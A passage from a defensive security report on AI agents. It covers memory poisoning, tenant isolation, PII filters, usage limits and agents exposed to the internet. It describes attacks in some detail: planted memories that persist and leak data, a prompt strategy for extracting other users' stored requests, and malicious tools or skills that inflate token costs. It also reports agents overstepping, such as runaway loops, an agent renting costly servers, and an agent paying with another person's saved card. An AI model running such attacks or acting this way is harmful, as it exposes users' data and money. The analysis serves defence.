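| Gemini, April 2025 | Leaked saved information | Yes | Google rolled back the model |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Planted lasting rules and leaked data | Yes | OpenAI fixed the specific routes |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Produced lasting insecure advice | No, though the installed code could probably have done so | Anthropic reduced the authority of memories |

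The two ChatGPT reports of 2024 come closest to a fair comparison, because the same researcher sent both to OpenAI about a month apart. The May report showed that planted memories persisted, but OpenAI did not accept it. The June report mainly added a way to send data out, a theft that persistence made much worse, and OpenAI then treated the problem as something to fix.

Tenable's ChatGPT report of December 2024 seems to be an exception, since it included a data leak and its timeline shows no fix. But the timeline ends about eleven weeks after Tenable sent the details. OpenAI took roughly three months to fix each of the two ChatGPT leaks in the table, so the timeline may end too early to show a fix.

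Anthropic's response on Claude Code is the clearest case of a vendor acting because planted memories could persist and influence the agent, without a demonstration of data theft. Anthropic could make a fairly simple change and keep the memory feature. Blocking every memory that comes from outside content would have inconvenienced users more.

Observed abuse is harder to link to any of these decisions. OpenAI opened its safety bounty a month after Microsoft published its findings, but didn't mention them in the announcement. Google had widened its programme four months before Microsoft published.

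### What separate accounts protect

These products all keep each account's memories separate. This rules out attacks such as MINJA, which need a shared memory, and limits the direct damage from a planted memory to the account that saved it.

Separate accounts did not stop the attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini because the attacks arrived in content that the victim's own assistant read. Leaked data also left through that assistant, which had permission to read it. The attacker had to reach each victim, but a single comment under a popular article could reach many people at once.

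On a developer's computer there may be even less separation. Claude Code keeps a memory file for each project, but Cisco's package ran with the developer's permissions and overwrote every project's file. A poisoned coding agent can also affect colleagues, for example by writing insecure code that the rest of the team then uses. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, describes how a single poisoned memory could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a task).

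## Personal data and secrets in shared services: Salesloft Drift and Asana

Separate accounts protect customers only if the service enforces the separation on every lookup and intruders can't get in by another route. In August 2025, intruders used access tokens stolen from Salesloft, the owner of an AI chat agent called Drift, to copy records belonging to Drift's business customers. Two months earlier Asana, which makes project-management software, had found that its new connection for AI assistants could show one organisation's data to another. Filtering would have done very little about Asana's fault, though a reviewer with a checklist might have recommended a PII filter for both services. A filter for secrets would have removed some of what the Drift intruders were looking for.

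### Where a filter can sit

A filter can inspect text at four points on its way through an agent, and each protects against different people.

| Position of the filter | Who no longer sees the data | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The model and its provider | The original documents, and tool results if the filter checks only what users type |
| Before memory | Anyone who can read the memory store, including the agent in later sessions | The current conversation and the logs |
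| Before logs | Staff and intruders who read the logs | Memory, and messages in transit |
| Before output | The person or service that receives the answer | Everything the system has already stored |

Filtering only final outputs misses many privacy violations. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, analysed 4,979 runs of five models on healthcare, finance, legal and corporate tasks. The privacy violation rate was 27.2% for final outputs and 57.8% for messages between agents and shared memory combined. An audit of outputs alone would have missed 41.7% of the violations. These percentages count violations in internal messages whether or not an outsider reads the messages, so they matter most for a service whose staff, customers or contractors can see the internal channels.

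A filter also needs a definition of what is private, and people disagree about this. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test for agents that serve several users. Each simulated user has nine items that are always private, plus others labelled from real people's survey answers, so the same category can be private for one user and not for another. The test places these facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and checks whether they reach the program that writes memories, the user's own memory store or another user's store. A fixed list of forbidden data types could cover the nine items but not the preferences that vary between users.

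Developers can also reduce what an agent keeps. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* tested agents that store a summary of key facts instead of whole conversations. On LongMemEval, this cut the extraction of planted secrets by 76% with Gemma 3 12B and 64% with GPT-4o-mini, and the agents kept nearly all of their ability to recall personal details. But deleting only the original conversations left the information recoverable from the summaries in roughly 20% of cases. A company that receives a customer's deletion request would therefore need to delete the summaries too.

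### How filters recognise personal data and secrets

The simplest filters match patterns. For example, long-term access keys for Amazon Web Services start with the letters AKIA, so a short rule can find most of them. Card numbers have a fixed length and a check digit, which lets a filter discard most random strings of digits.

Many passwords and tokens have no fixed prefix, so scanners also measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is entropy, calculated from the share *p* of each character in the string:

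entropy per character = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A string of identical characters scores 0 bits of entropy per character. A long random token written in hexadecimal, which has 16 possible digits, scores close to 4. The word "password" scores 2.75 and eight different characters score 3, so entropy barely separates a weak password from a strong one at that length. It works better on long strings, but it also flags harmless ones, such as the identifiers that software tools give to saved versions of a file.

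Names and addresses rarely follow a pattern, so developers detect them with trained recognisers, which are models that learn from labelled examples to assign each word a category and a probability. A recogniser can use the surrounding words to distinguish a customer called "Jordan" from the country. The developer sets the minimum probability for masking a word. Raising this threshold masks less harmless text but misses more personal data.

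In Karunanidhi's tests of the Aegis memory filter, the secret detector missed 38% of indirect attacks and wrongly refused 0.09% of genuine exchanges. These rates give a rough idea of both kinds of error for secrets, though the attacks were not a sample of real credentials.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.09% matters when real secrets are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 support messages, of which 100 contain a working key. A filter that catches 90% of the keys and wrongly flags 0.09% of the other messages finds 90 keys, misses ten and raises about 90 false alarms, so about half of its alerts are wrong. That is acceptable if the filter only masks a string in a support ticket, but it wastes more time if a person has to review each alert.

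### When masking breaks the task

Besides raising false alarms, a filter can correctly mask something the agent needs. Suppose a customer gives two email addresses and asks the agent to write only to the second. If the filter replaces both with the word EMAIL, the agent can't tell them apart and has no address to write to.

Numbered placeholders solve part of this problem. The model receives EMAIL-1 and EMAIL-2 in place of real addresses and selects which to use, and a separate program inserts the real address when the message is sent. The model and its provider never receive the address. The method fails when the task depends on the real value, such as working out from a date of birth whether someone qualifies for a pension. It also creates a table linking placeholders to real values, which the developer has to protect.

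Secrets are usually easier to mask than personal data. An agent that uses a password rarely needs to see it, so a separate program can supply it at login. This is a good reason to treat "add a PII filter" and "keep credentials out of stored text" as separate findings, and often to address the credentials first.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one program act inside another without a person typing a password each time.

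According to The Record, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and stole customers' tokens. In September CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were there.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From 8 to at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. They then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS access keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database. Google concluded that they mainly aimed to collect credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the intruders had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small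 number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The stolen tokens were genuine, so the intruders received the access that each company had given to its chat agent. They did not need to deceive Drift's language model to steal the tokens or to attack Salesforce. According to Google, there was also no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

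Cloudflare, which provides security and network services, was one of those companies. The intruders logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking how much they could download (Cloudflare, 2025). On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The export included customers' contact details and whatever customers had written to support, but no attachments.

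Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send passwords or keys, but some paste them into a ticket when trying to fix a problem. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens, which give programs access to customers' Cloudflare accounts. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

### How much redaction would have helped

Redaction could have removed much of what the intruders wanted, though it would not have kept them out. Cloudflare's staff found the 104 tokens with custom scanners that used text patterns and entropy. They built the scanners after learning of the theft on 23 August and were replacing tokens within the same week. Running the same kind of scan on each ticket as it arrived could have masked those tokens before the theft.

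Because Cloudflare issues the tokens itself, it could also have cancelled any token that appeared in a ticket and told the customer to create another. Cancelling a token protects the customer even if an earlier email or chat contains it, whereas masking protects only the copy in the ticket system.

The 104 tokens are only those that Cloudflare's scanners recognised. Customers may also have pasted passwords to other services in formats that Cloudflare had no reason to look for, and Cloudflare advised them to replace any credential they had ever shared in a ticket. Redaction would have left most of the remaining text in place, because support staff need to know who wrote to them and how the customer's systems are configured. An intruder can use the same information to write a convincing fraudulent email.

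Cloudflare saw the intruders using TruffleHog, an open-source secret scanner, and Larsen and colleagues recommend that affected companies run it too. If an ordinary scanner can find a secret, a thief will probably find it within minutes, so catching such secrets is a sensible minimum standard for a filter.

Stopping the export would have required different controls. Cloudflare recommends giving outside applications the least access they need, limiting which network addresses they can connect from, and setting alerts for large exports. The final export came from a rented DigitalOcean server, so restricting access to Drift's normal addresses would probably have blocked it. Someone already inside Drift's cloud environment might have got around that restriction, so it and the filter would have worked well together.

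Cloudflare's staff could see that tickets could contain keys, and an outside chat agent could read the tickets. Those two facts justified a secret scan before August 2025, even without a known exploit, especially as the scan took only days to build. The case for masking every name and address was much weaker, because support staff would have lost information they used daily.

### Asana's fault and what could cross between organisations

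Asana's case involved no theft. On 1 May 2025, Asana released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI assistants to connect to outside services. The server let people ask an assistant such as ChatGPT about their Asana projects. Asana's *MCP Server* described the feature as an experimental beta, provided "as is".

UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, reports that Asana discovered a bug on 4 June and took the server offline. The bug appears to date from the server's release about five weeks earlier. A user of the server could have seen another organisation's projects, teams, tasks and other Asana objects, within the limits of users' permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* adds that the data could include discussions and uploaded files.

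Asana told customers about the bug on 16 June, 12 days after finding it. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) preserves the public status notices, which called the outage "maintenance" until 16 June. The server came back online on 17 June.

About 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected, Asana told BleepingComputer. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, so the figure seems to count customers whose data may have been exposed, not those whose data outsiders saw. Asana had no indication that anyone viewed the data, and it asked customers to check for other organisations' information and delete any they found. In its report for the quarter ending 31 July 2025, Asana attributed the incident to a flaw in how it had implemented the feature.

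Asana needed tenant isolation to prevent this fault, not a PII filter. The service had to check which customer, or tenant, each request came from and return only the data that customer was allowed to see. A PII filter would have left most of the data at risk readable, because it was ordinary business information, such as the name of an unannounced product or the deadline for a takeover bid. If Asana had masked everything sensitive, the rightful owners would have lost access to it too.

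Ordinary use could expose the data, so waiting for an exploit would not have helped the developer. A developer can also test for the fault without an exploit by creating two organisations, putting a distinctive task in one and trying to retrieve it from the other by every route the new feature offers.

### Relevance is not permission

Agents make isolation harder because they often find information by searching for whatever best matches a question. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that search ranks documents by relevance, which has nothing to do with who may read them. If two competing companies store their price lists in one index, a question about prices may return the competitor's list first. A safe search for user *u* and question *q* should return only documents *d* that meet two conditions:

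relevance(*q*, *d*) > threshold, and permission(*u*, *d*) = permit

In Arceo and Narsing's tests, searches without the second condition leaked another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of probes. Permission checks eliminated the leaks and added negligible delay. The high leak rate is unsurprising because the tested system had nothing to prevent leaks. The negligible delay is more useful for a developer to know, though Arceo and Narsing were testing software that their employer, Red Hat, helps to develop.

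They require the check to happen before the text reaches the model, because a model may repeat anything it has been given. Applying the check during the database search also keeps other tenants' documents from crowding out the user's own. If the database finds the five best matches first and then removes other tenants' documents, all five may disappear, and the user gets no answer even though their own files contain one.

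A service can also isolate data at the wrong level. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service that separated customers but did not properly separate the agents within one customer's account. An agent with the customer's key could fetch all 164 test records outside its permitted scope if it knew their identifiers. Search exposed forbidden records in 44% of the 164 probes. Only a customer with more than one agent would need the finer separation, such as a company that runs one agent for personnel files and another for the sales team.

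### Extracting other users' data from shared memory

When customers share an agent's memory, a curious or hostile one can ask it for other people's data. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how much such a customer could get from two agents, each with 200 past user requests in its memory. One agent answered clinicians' questions about health records, much like the agent in the MINJA tests, and the other shopped online. Both used GPT-4o and, for each new request, retrieved the most similar past requests as examples.

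The attacker could only send requests, like any customer. In each prompt, the attacker claimed to have lost the earlier examples, asked for them back, and specified a form of output the agent could produce. The shopping agent could not simply print text, so the attacker told it to type the examples into the shop's search box.

| | Health-records agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Past requests retrieved per prompt | 4 | 3 |
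| Different requests retrieved with 30 prompts | 55 | 27 |
| Different requests extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Share of the whole memory | 25% | 13% |

The agents revealed nearly everything they retrieved. The attacker's main difficulty was that similar prompts kept retrieving the same entries. With 50 prompts, the attacker could extract more than 30% of the memory from agents that matched requests by spelling, and more than 10% from agents that matched them by meaning. Limiting requests would not help much against an attacker who needs only 30 requests.

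The researchers describe a larger memory as riskier because the number of extracted requests generally rose with its size. For the health-records agent, the number rose from 31 of 50 entries to 59 of 500. But the share dropped from 62% to 12%, so each person's chance of exposure fell. Both figures matter to an operator, since even one leaked diagnosis can be serious.

These agents stored every user's requests together. The researchers acknowledge that a separate memory for each user would limit what an attacker could reach. Removing patients' names before storage would also help, and might have little effect on the agent's answers because it uses old requests mainly as examples of how to answer new ones. However, a rare diagnosis can still identify a patient. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports other experiments in which separate stores, filtering by owner,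 or checking who owns retrieved text could each block leaks between users.

More recent models handle accidental exposure fairly well. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store. In their main setup, the search returned someone else's credential for 84.7% of the apps a task required. Across 54 versions of the store, only separating it by user removed the exposure. Yet the agents rarely used the wrong login. When the notes were written as records of past sessions, DeepSeek's model never did so in 60 runs.

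The result was much worse in a deliberately difficult test, in which the researchers removed the user's own credential for one app and presented another person's as the user's. Each of the seven models then logged in to the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card, and the benchmark marked the task as a success. Naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 matched runs to 1, but much of it returned when the recorded owner was wrong.

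The conclusion by So and colleagues that exposure is a poor measure of harm is reasonable when every user is honest. But an attacker who can ask the agent to repeat its notes doesn't need the agent to misuse a password. A service open to the public should therefore separate the stores and treat owner names as an additional protection.

*memorywire* (2026) describes an open-source memory tool whose developers followed this order. The tool already restricts every search to one agent's identifier and logs it. Its threat model lists three missing controls on reading, all planned as hardening for the next version: a limit on how often a caller can search, masking of individual fields, and approval for sensitive reads. This order makes sense if each customer has a separate identifier, because the missing controls then mostly concern a caller who already has access to that customer's agent.

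Isolating users' accounts does not prevent every leak. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how a malicious tool can collect a user's memories from the requests that the user's own agent sends it, without accessing anyone else's account.

### A local agent with a remote model

A single-user local agent can keep its owner's transcripts and memories on the owner's disk. No other customer can search them there, so there are no tenants to isolate from each other. OpenClaw's rule of one gateway per trust boundary relies on this.

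If the agent calls a remote model, however, each request can include the owner's question, retrieved memories and any file the agent has just opened. The owner then depends on how the provider of that shared service isolates customers' data, logs requests and controls staff access. Friends and colleagues whose emails the agent reads also depend on this, usually without knowing it.

For this owner, filtering what the model receives matters more than filtering what goes into memory or logs, and secrets should take priority over personal data. An agent that opens a settings file while fixing a program may send the access keys in it to the provider. The task rarely requires the keys' values, so placeholders can usually replace them without affecting the work. But an email assistant can't do much with messages whose names, dates and addresses are all missing. Owners who need that information to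 stay private can run a model locally, if a smaller one is good enough for the work.

Transcripts on disk also need some care, because an owner may attach one to a public bug report or copy it to a cloud backup. Any secrets in it could then be exposed, as they were in Cloudflare's tickets. In many cases, scanning a transcript for secrets before sharing it is enough, and a permanent filter isn't needed.

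### What the GDPR requires of companies and private users

European data protection law makes a similar distinction between the private owner and the company. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with technical and organisational measures that are "appropriate to the risk". They must consider the likelihood and severity of harm to people, the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the processing. The article mentions pseudonymisation (which includes replacing names with placeholders), encryption and regular testing of security measures, but not PII filters or tenant isolation.

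The duty applies to the organisation that decides why and how to use the data (the controller) and to an organisation that handles it on the controller's behalf (a processor). A company that stores its staff's tasks in a project-management service is typically a controller, and the service is its processor. Both still have the duty when a feature is labelled an experimental beta.

A company can violate Article 32 of the GDPR before anyone steals data, because the article requires security measures appropriate to the risk. A company that let customers search each other's health records would struggle to defend itself by saying that no exploit existed, since the risk would be severe and a permission check would cost little. Violations can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

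In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on claims arising from a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that unauthorised access alone does not show that a data controller's security measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were appropriate. A company that postpones a control therefore has a practical reason to record why, including who could reach the data, what the control would cost and what else protects the data.

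The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Someone who uses an agent to sort family email has no duty under Article 32 to filter the names in it, even though a leak could hurt the senders. The exemption covers people's private correspondence and address books, whereas a company processes other people's data for its own purposes, often on a large scale, and those people can't inspect its security.

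The exemption depends on the activity, so it doesn't cover a freelance accountant who runs the same agent on the same laptop to read clients' email. In 2014 the Court of Justice decided that it didn't cover a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed a public street. It also doesn't cover companies that supply tools and services for personal use, so a model provider still has duties for the personal data it receives from a hobbyist's agent.

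## Usage limits that agent frameworks leave to developers

Usage limits mainly protect money and availability, while filters and permission checks protect data. Many developers build agents on a framework, which supplies the loop of model calls and tool calls. Microsoft tells developers not to assume that its Agent Framework also supplies usage limits. The framework does not limit the length of inputs and outputs or the rate of requests "because it doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario".

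Microsoft leaves three limits to the developer. A cap on input length stops a huge message from overflowing the model's context or tying up the service. A cap on output length is usually set through an option that the model provider offers. A limit on request rates helps prevent cost overruns and abuse. By default, the agent's tools also run without anyone's approval, so there may be no one to interrupt a loop. Microsoft's list doesn't include a cap on the total cost of a task, the limit many owners would want most.

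### Which cap stops which problem

A reviewer who writes "no rate limit" could mean any of several controls. The table compares five of them.

| Cap | Runaway loop | Hostile user | One customer starving others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute from each caller | No help if one request started the loop | Slows a flood, but not one expensive request | Helps if requests cost about the same |
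| Tokens per task | Stops it | Limits each task, but not the number of tasks | Helps a little |
| Tool calls per task | Stops it if the loop uses tools | Limits each task, but not the number of tasks | Helps a little |
| Spending per day | Stops it when the money runs out | Limits the loss | Helps only if each customer has a separate cap |
| Tasks running at once | No help, because a loop needs only one | Limits parallel attacks | Stops it if each customer has a separate cap |

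An agent that gets stuck and makes 20 model calls a minute at $0.05 each costs $60 an hour, or $480 over an unattended eight-hour night. A limit of 20 calls a minute would allow all of this spending because it doesn't cap the total.

If the owner is the agent's only user, they don't need separate quotas. A $20 daily cap stops the loop after 20 minutes and 400 calls. It might also stop a legitimate overnight job that needs $35, but the owner can raise the cap in the morning.

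Now suppose 500 customers share the service, each normally uses $1 a day, and the provider can afford $1,000 a day in total.

| Caps | When one customer's loop stops | Provider's maximum daily cost | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per customer | After 20 minutes | $10,000 | None, if there is enough capacity |
| $1,000 for the whole service | When the whole budget is gone | $1,000 | Ten loops would stop everyone's service within 100 minutes |
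| $10 per customer and $1,000 overall | After 10 minutes | $1,000 | None until about 56 customers reach their caps |

The last design is the best of the three, but a hostile user who can open 56 free accounts could still shut the service down for the day. The provider would need to check new accounts, for example by requiring a payment card, and cap how many tasks each customer can run at once. Without that cap, if the service can run 50 tasks at once, one customer could start 50 slow ones and make everyone else wait without spending much.

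### Limits for each caller on AWS

AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has a gateway between callers and the models and tools they use. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains how to set a separate rate for each caller, identified by login, and for each tool. The operator can also limit tokens per minute and simultaneous connections, or block a caller by setting the rate to zero. A request must meet every limit that applies to it. One limit can hold up to 1,000 entries, enough to give each of the 500 customers its own.

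These settings prevent one customer from using up everyone's capacity, but a rate limit is a poor substitute for a daily budget. To hold a customer to $10 a day with a rate limit alone, the operator in the example would have to allow only one $0.05 call about every seven minutes, which would make the agent too slow to use. The operator therefore needs a rate limit high enough for bursts of work and a separate count of the day's spending.

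By default, AWS's gateway lets requests through if the rate-limiting service is down or the gateway can't identify the caller. AWS warns operators not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary. This default makes sense for limits meant to keep usage fair, since a fault in the limiter would otherwise cut off every customer. It makes less sense for a spending cap, because an agent stuck in a loop could keep spending until the fault was fixed.

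### Bills from loops and stolen access

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes the best-documented runaway loop, which Churchill (2026) retells in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company used an agent to correct anomalies in its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. The loop, which involved no attacker, made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

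That works out at roughly $3.33 a call. A limit of 20 calls a minute would have reduced the bill to about $4,000 an hour, and a limit of 100 calls per task would have stopped the loop at about $333, if the whole loop ran as one task. Neither limit would have prevented the damage from the first bad writes to the accounts, which depended on the agent's permissions.

A prepaid balance limits spending only if it can run out. Lichtenberg's *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (2026) describes what an agent at Maxio, a billing software company, spent over a weekend. According to Churchill's *The token wallet that refilled itself* (2026), the agent's balance was set to refill by charging another $1,000 to the chief executive's card whenever it reached zero.

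Token caps also don't limit an agent's other spending. In May 2026 an agent rented five oversized cloud servers to scan a hobby network and ran up a $6,531 AWS bill in a day (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

Thieves can avoid the agent's limits by stealing the key to its model account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports bills of more than $100,000 in one day. A cap inside the agent doesn't count these calls, so the owner also needs a cap on the account itself. These cases don't show how common large bills are, because few people publicise small losses from a runaway loop.

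### Attacks that inflate an agent's token use

An attacker can raise an agent's costs without a login by controlling a tool that it uses. In most agents, each tool result stays in the conversation, and the provider charges for the whole conversation again at every later model call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, express the total input over *N* calls as:

total input = *N* × *P* + (*N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2) × *T*

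Here *P* is the length of the starting prompt and *T* is the average length of a tool result. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 700 tokens each, five calls use 12,000 input tokens and 50 calls use 907,500. Ten times as many calls use about 76 times as much input. The attacker only has to return plausible results that keep the agent making calls, such as a note that more matches are on the next page.

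Three experiments in 2026 measured attacks of this kind.

| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Where it ran | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens* | A tool server | A simulator with six models | 65 to 658 times the output tokens |
| Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain* | An installed skill | A full OpenClaw installation with three models | 2.7 to 16.4 times the input tokens |
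| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly just the results of an approved tool | A test program with six model families | Up to $3.40 a session, against $0.025 for the costliest harmless one |

The largest multipliers make the attacks sound more expensive than they were. The 658-fold increase was from 87 output tokens to 57,255 for one model. Zhang and colleagues also report a multiplier of 14,293, but it compares a session's total input with its own first call, so a very short first prompt inflates it. Their dollar figures are more useful, though the harmless sessions had a different task.

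Dong and Lu give the most realistic costs for a personal agent. They tested a skill that made the agent submit a long list of numbers at each of several stages, supposedly to check a data source's "freshness". In the most demanding version, with 2,000 numbers and five stages, the cost of a request rose from $0.02 to $0.29 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from $0.19 to $1.01 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude also failed to return the answer. An owner might not notice one request at that price, but 100 scheduled requests a day with Claude would cost $101 instead of $19. A $20 daily cap would stop the agent after about 20 requests.

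The cap on output length in Microsoft's list does little against these attacks. Zhou and colleagues limited each response to 16,384 tokens, but the agents still used more than 60,000 tokens per task by producing several long responses. Checking the final answer doesn't help much either. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 96.2% of the time under attack and 98.1% of the time when not attacked.

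Limiting the number of steps is more promising. When Zhang and colleagues limited sessions to four turns, the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as a matching harmless session. Most of the expense in longer sessions came from keeping the agent running.

### When a cap stops legitimate work

Strict step limits also interrupt long tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive rounds of tool calls on 60 legitimate workflows that needed eight to 12 steps. The limit interrupted all 60 in the sixth round. They changed the rule to stop long chains of tool calls only when the conversation was also growing suspiciously fast. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of defences still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But a separate $0.10 budget stopped seven of the workflows.

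Another test ran 24 workflows twice, once with a fixed $0.10 budget and once with a budget that could rise to $0.13 or $0.16 as the agent reached verified milestones. Thirteen workflows finished with the fixed budget and 22 with the flexible one. All nine tasks that the fixed budget interrupted had already passed nine of their ten milestones, so most of the money spent on them was wasted. Average spending per session was lower with the fixed budget, at about $0.099 compared with $0.113, but each finished task cost more, at roughly $0.18 compared with $0.12.

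The flexible budget also had a higher ceiling, so the test doesn't show that checking milestones helped. A fixed cap of $0.16 might have done just as well. A developer can avoid most of this problem by recording what ordinary tasks cost for a week or two and setting the cap well above the most expensive. Pausing a task at the cap and requesting more money also wastes much less work than ending it. The request should go to a person or a separate program, because an agent in a loop may well report that it is nearly finished.

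Shortening the conversation can cut costs without stopping the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with two model providers on 12 tasks that depended on earlier tool results. When they replaced old results with short factual summaries, the agents completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. When they deleted the old results instead, the agents completed only two with each. On a separate set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 30% more than summarising.

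### OpenClaw's limit on administrative writes

OpenClaw limits each device to 30 administrative writes of each type per minute. Changing settings and installing a plugin are examples of these writes. The maintainers say the limit is "not a security boundary", because anyone making these requests already has administrator access. An attacker with that access could do serious damage with one write. The limit exists to contain a faulty program or agent that repeats a resource-intensive operation, and a person using the controls by hand never reaches it.

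This limit is a good example of hardening that is justified without a known exploit, because it hardly affects legitimate users and reduces the damage from an ordinary programming mistake. It shouldn't count as protection against intruders, and a way around it shouldn't be rated a serious vulnerability, since a loop that alternates between three types of write can already make 90 a minute.

The limit doesn't cap spending on model calls either. OpenClaw's reference page on rate limits covers logins, connections, administrative writes, new sessions and restarts, but not model calls, tokens or money. One component can start up to 120 new sessions every ten seconds. If each session began with a $0.05 model call, a faulty program could spend $2,160 an hour without exceeding that limit. The OpenClaw agent that used two million tokens overnight in a retry loop would not have reached any of these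 limits.

### A default that developers can raise

Microsoft is right that no single number suits every application, but this is mainly an argument against low defaults. A support chatbot may need five model calls while a coding agent needs hundreds, so a framework that shipped with the five-round limit would break a lot of working software. A default of 500 model calls per task would not interrupt most ordinary work, and it would have stopped the loop in Mandiant's case at about $1,700 if the loop was a single task. Developers with longer jobs could raise the limit by changing one line of code.

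Even a loose default limit can stop an agent between two related changes and leave the work half done, and some developers will take the default as a sign that they needn't think about limits. The delay from checking limits is too small to be a serious objection. Microsoft (2026) describes a separate toolkit that plugs into Agent Framework and checks every tool call against a policy in under 0.1 milliseconds.

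Some evidence suggests that limits are rare when each developer has to add them. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP tool servers and connections. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard they looked for, and one limited cost. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit closed the researchers' report because they held that the host application, which runs the agent, should control what goes back to the model. That is a fair answer for a toolkit that only carries tool results, and it also means that the low count is weak evidence about host applications. It is a weaker answer for a framework that runs the loop itself, because the framework makes each model call and could easily count them.

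For developers who have to add their own limits, *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) recommends a token cap at the gateway, caps on steps and retries in the agent's code, and budget alerts. Alerts are the weakest of these against a fast loop, because the agent in Mandiant's case spent $50,000 in less time than many people take to read an email. Operators have to set quotas for individual customers themselves, since a framework's makers don't know who the customers are or what they pay.

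## Agents built for local use and exposed to the internet

Per-customer quotas only work if the operator knows who can send requests. Owners of personal agents sometimes don't, because software designed for one person's computer can end up on the public internet after a single change, or without any deliberate change. A control that was reasonable to leave out on a private machine might then have been enough to keep strangers out.

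### How a local agent becomes public

A program listening on the address 127.0.0.1, or localhost, accepts connections only from the same computer, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the computer is connected to. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives localhost as the default on ordinary computers. An owner who wants to reach the agent from a phone can change one setting to open it to the local network. At home, this exposes the agent only to the household, because the router normally blocks uninvited connections from outside. If the owner then copies the configuration to a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can connect to the agent.

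When OpenClaw detects that it is running in a container and the owner hasn't chosen an address, it listens on 0.0.0.0 instead of localhost. A container runs a program in an isolated environment, usually with its own private network, so "localhost" inside it means the container itself. An agent listening only there would be unreachable even from the owner's browser. Listening on 0.0.0.0 may also let other containers on the same network connect, but computers on the internet normally can't until the owner links one of the machine's ports to the container.

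Docker, a widely used container system, routes traffic for ports published from a container around the ordinary firewall rules for incoming connections. An owner can therefore block OpenClaw's port in UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, and still leave it open to the internet. OpenClaw's maintainers supply extra firewall rules for this case and a command for checking the result.

A reverse proxy often runs on the same machine as the gateway, so strangers connecting through it can appear to come from localhost and get the trust meant for local programs. OpenClaw looks for the headers that proxies usually add, and doesn't treat a connection that has them as local unless the owner has configured the proxy as trusted. The proxy also has to replace any address header that a visitor supplies, because adding to it would preserve any false address the visitor had put there.

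These mistakes are less dangerous if the agent still requires a login. OpenClaw will not start on a non-local address without one, and it rejects blank passwords and the placeholder values in its own published examples. Someone who accidentally exposes a current version therefore usually exposes a login page. This is an example of defence in depth, since the login protects the owner when the assumption of local use fails.

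### What the published counts measured

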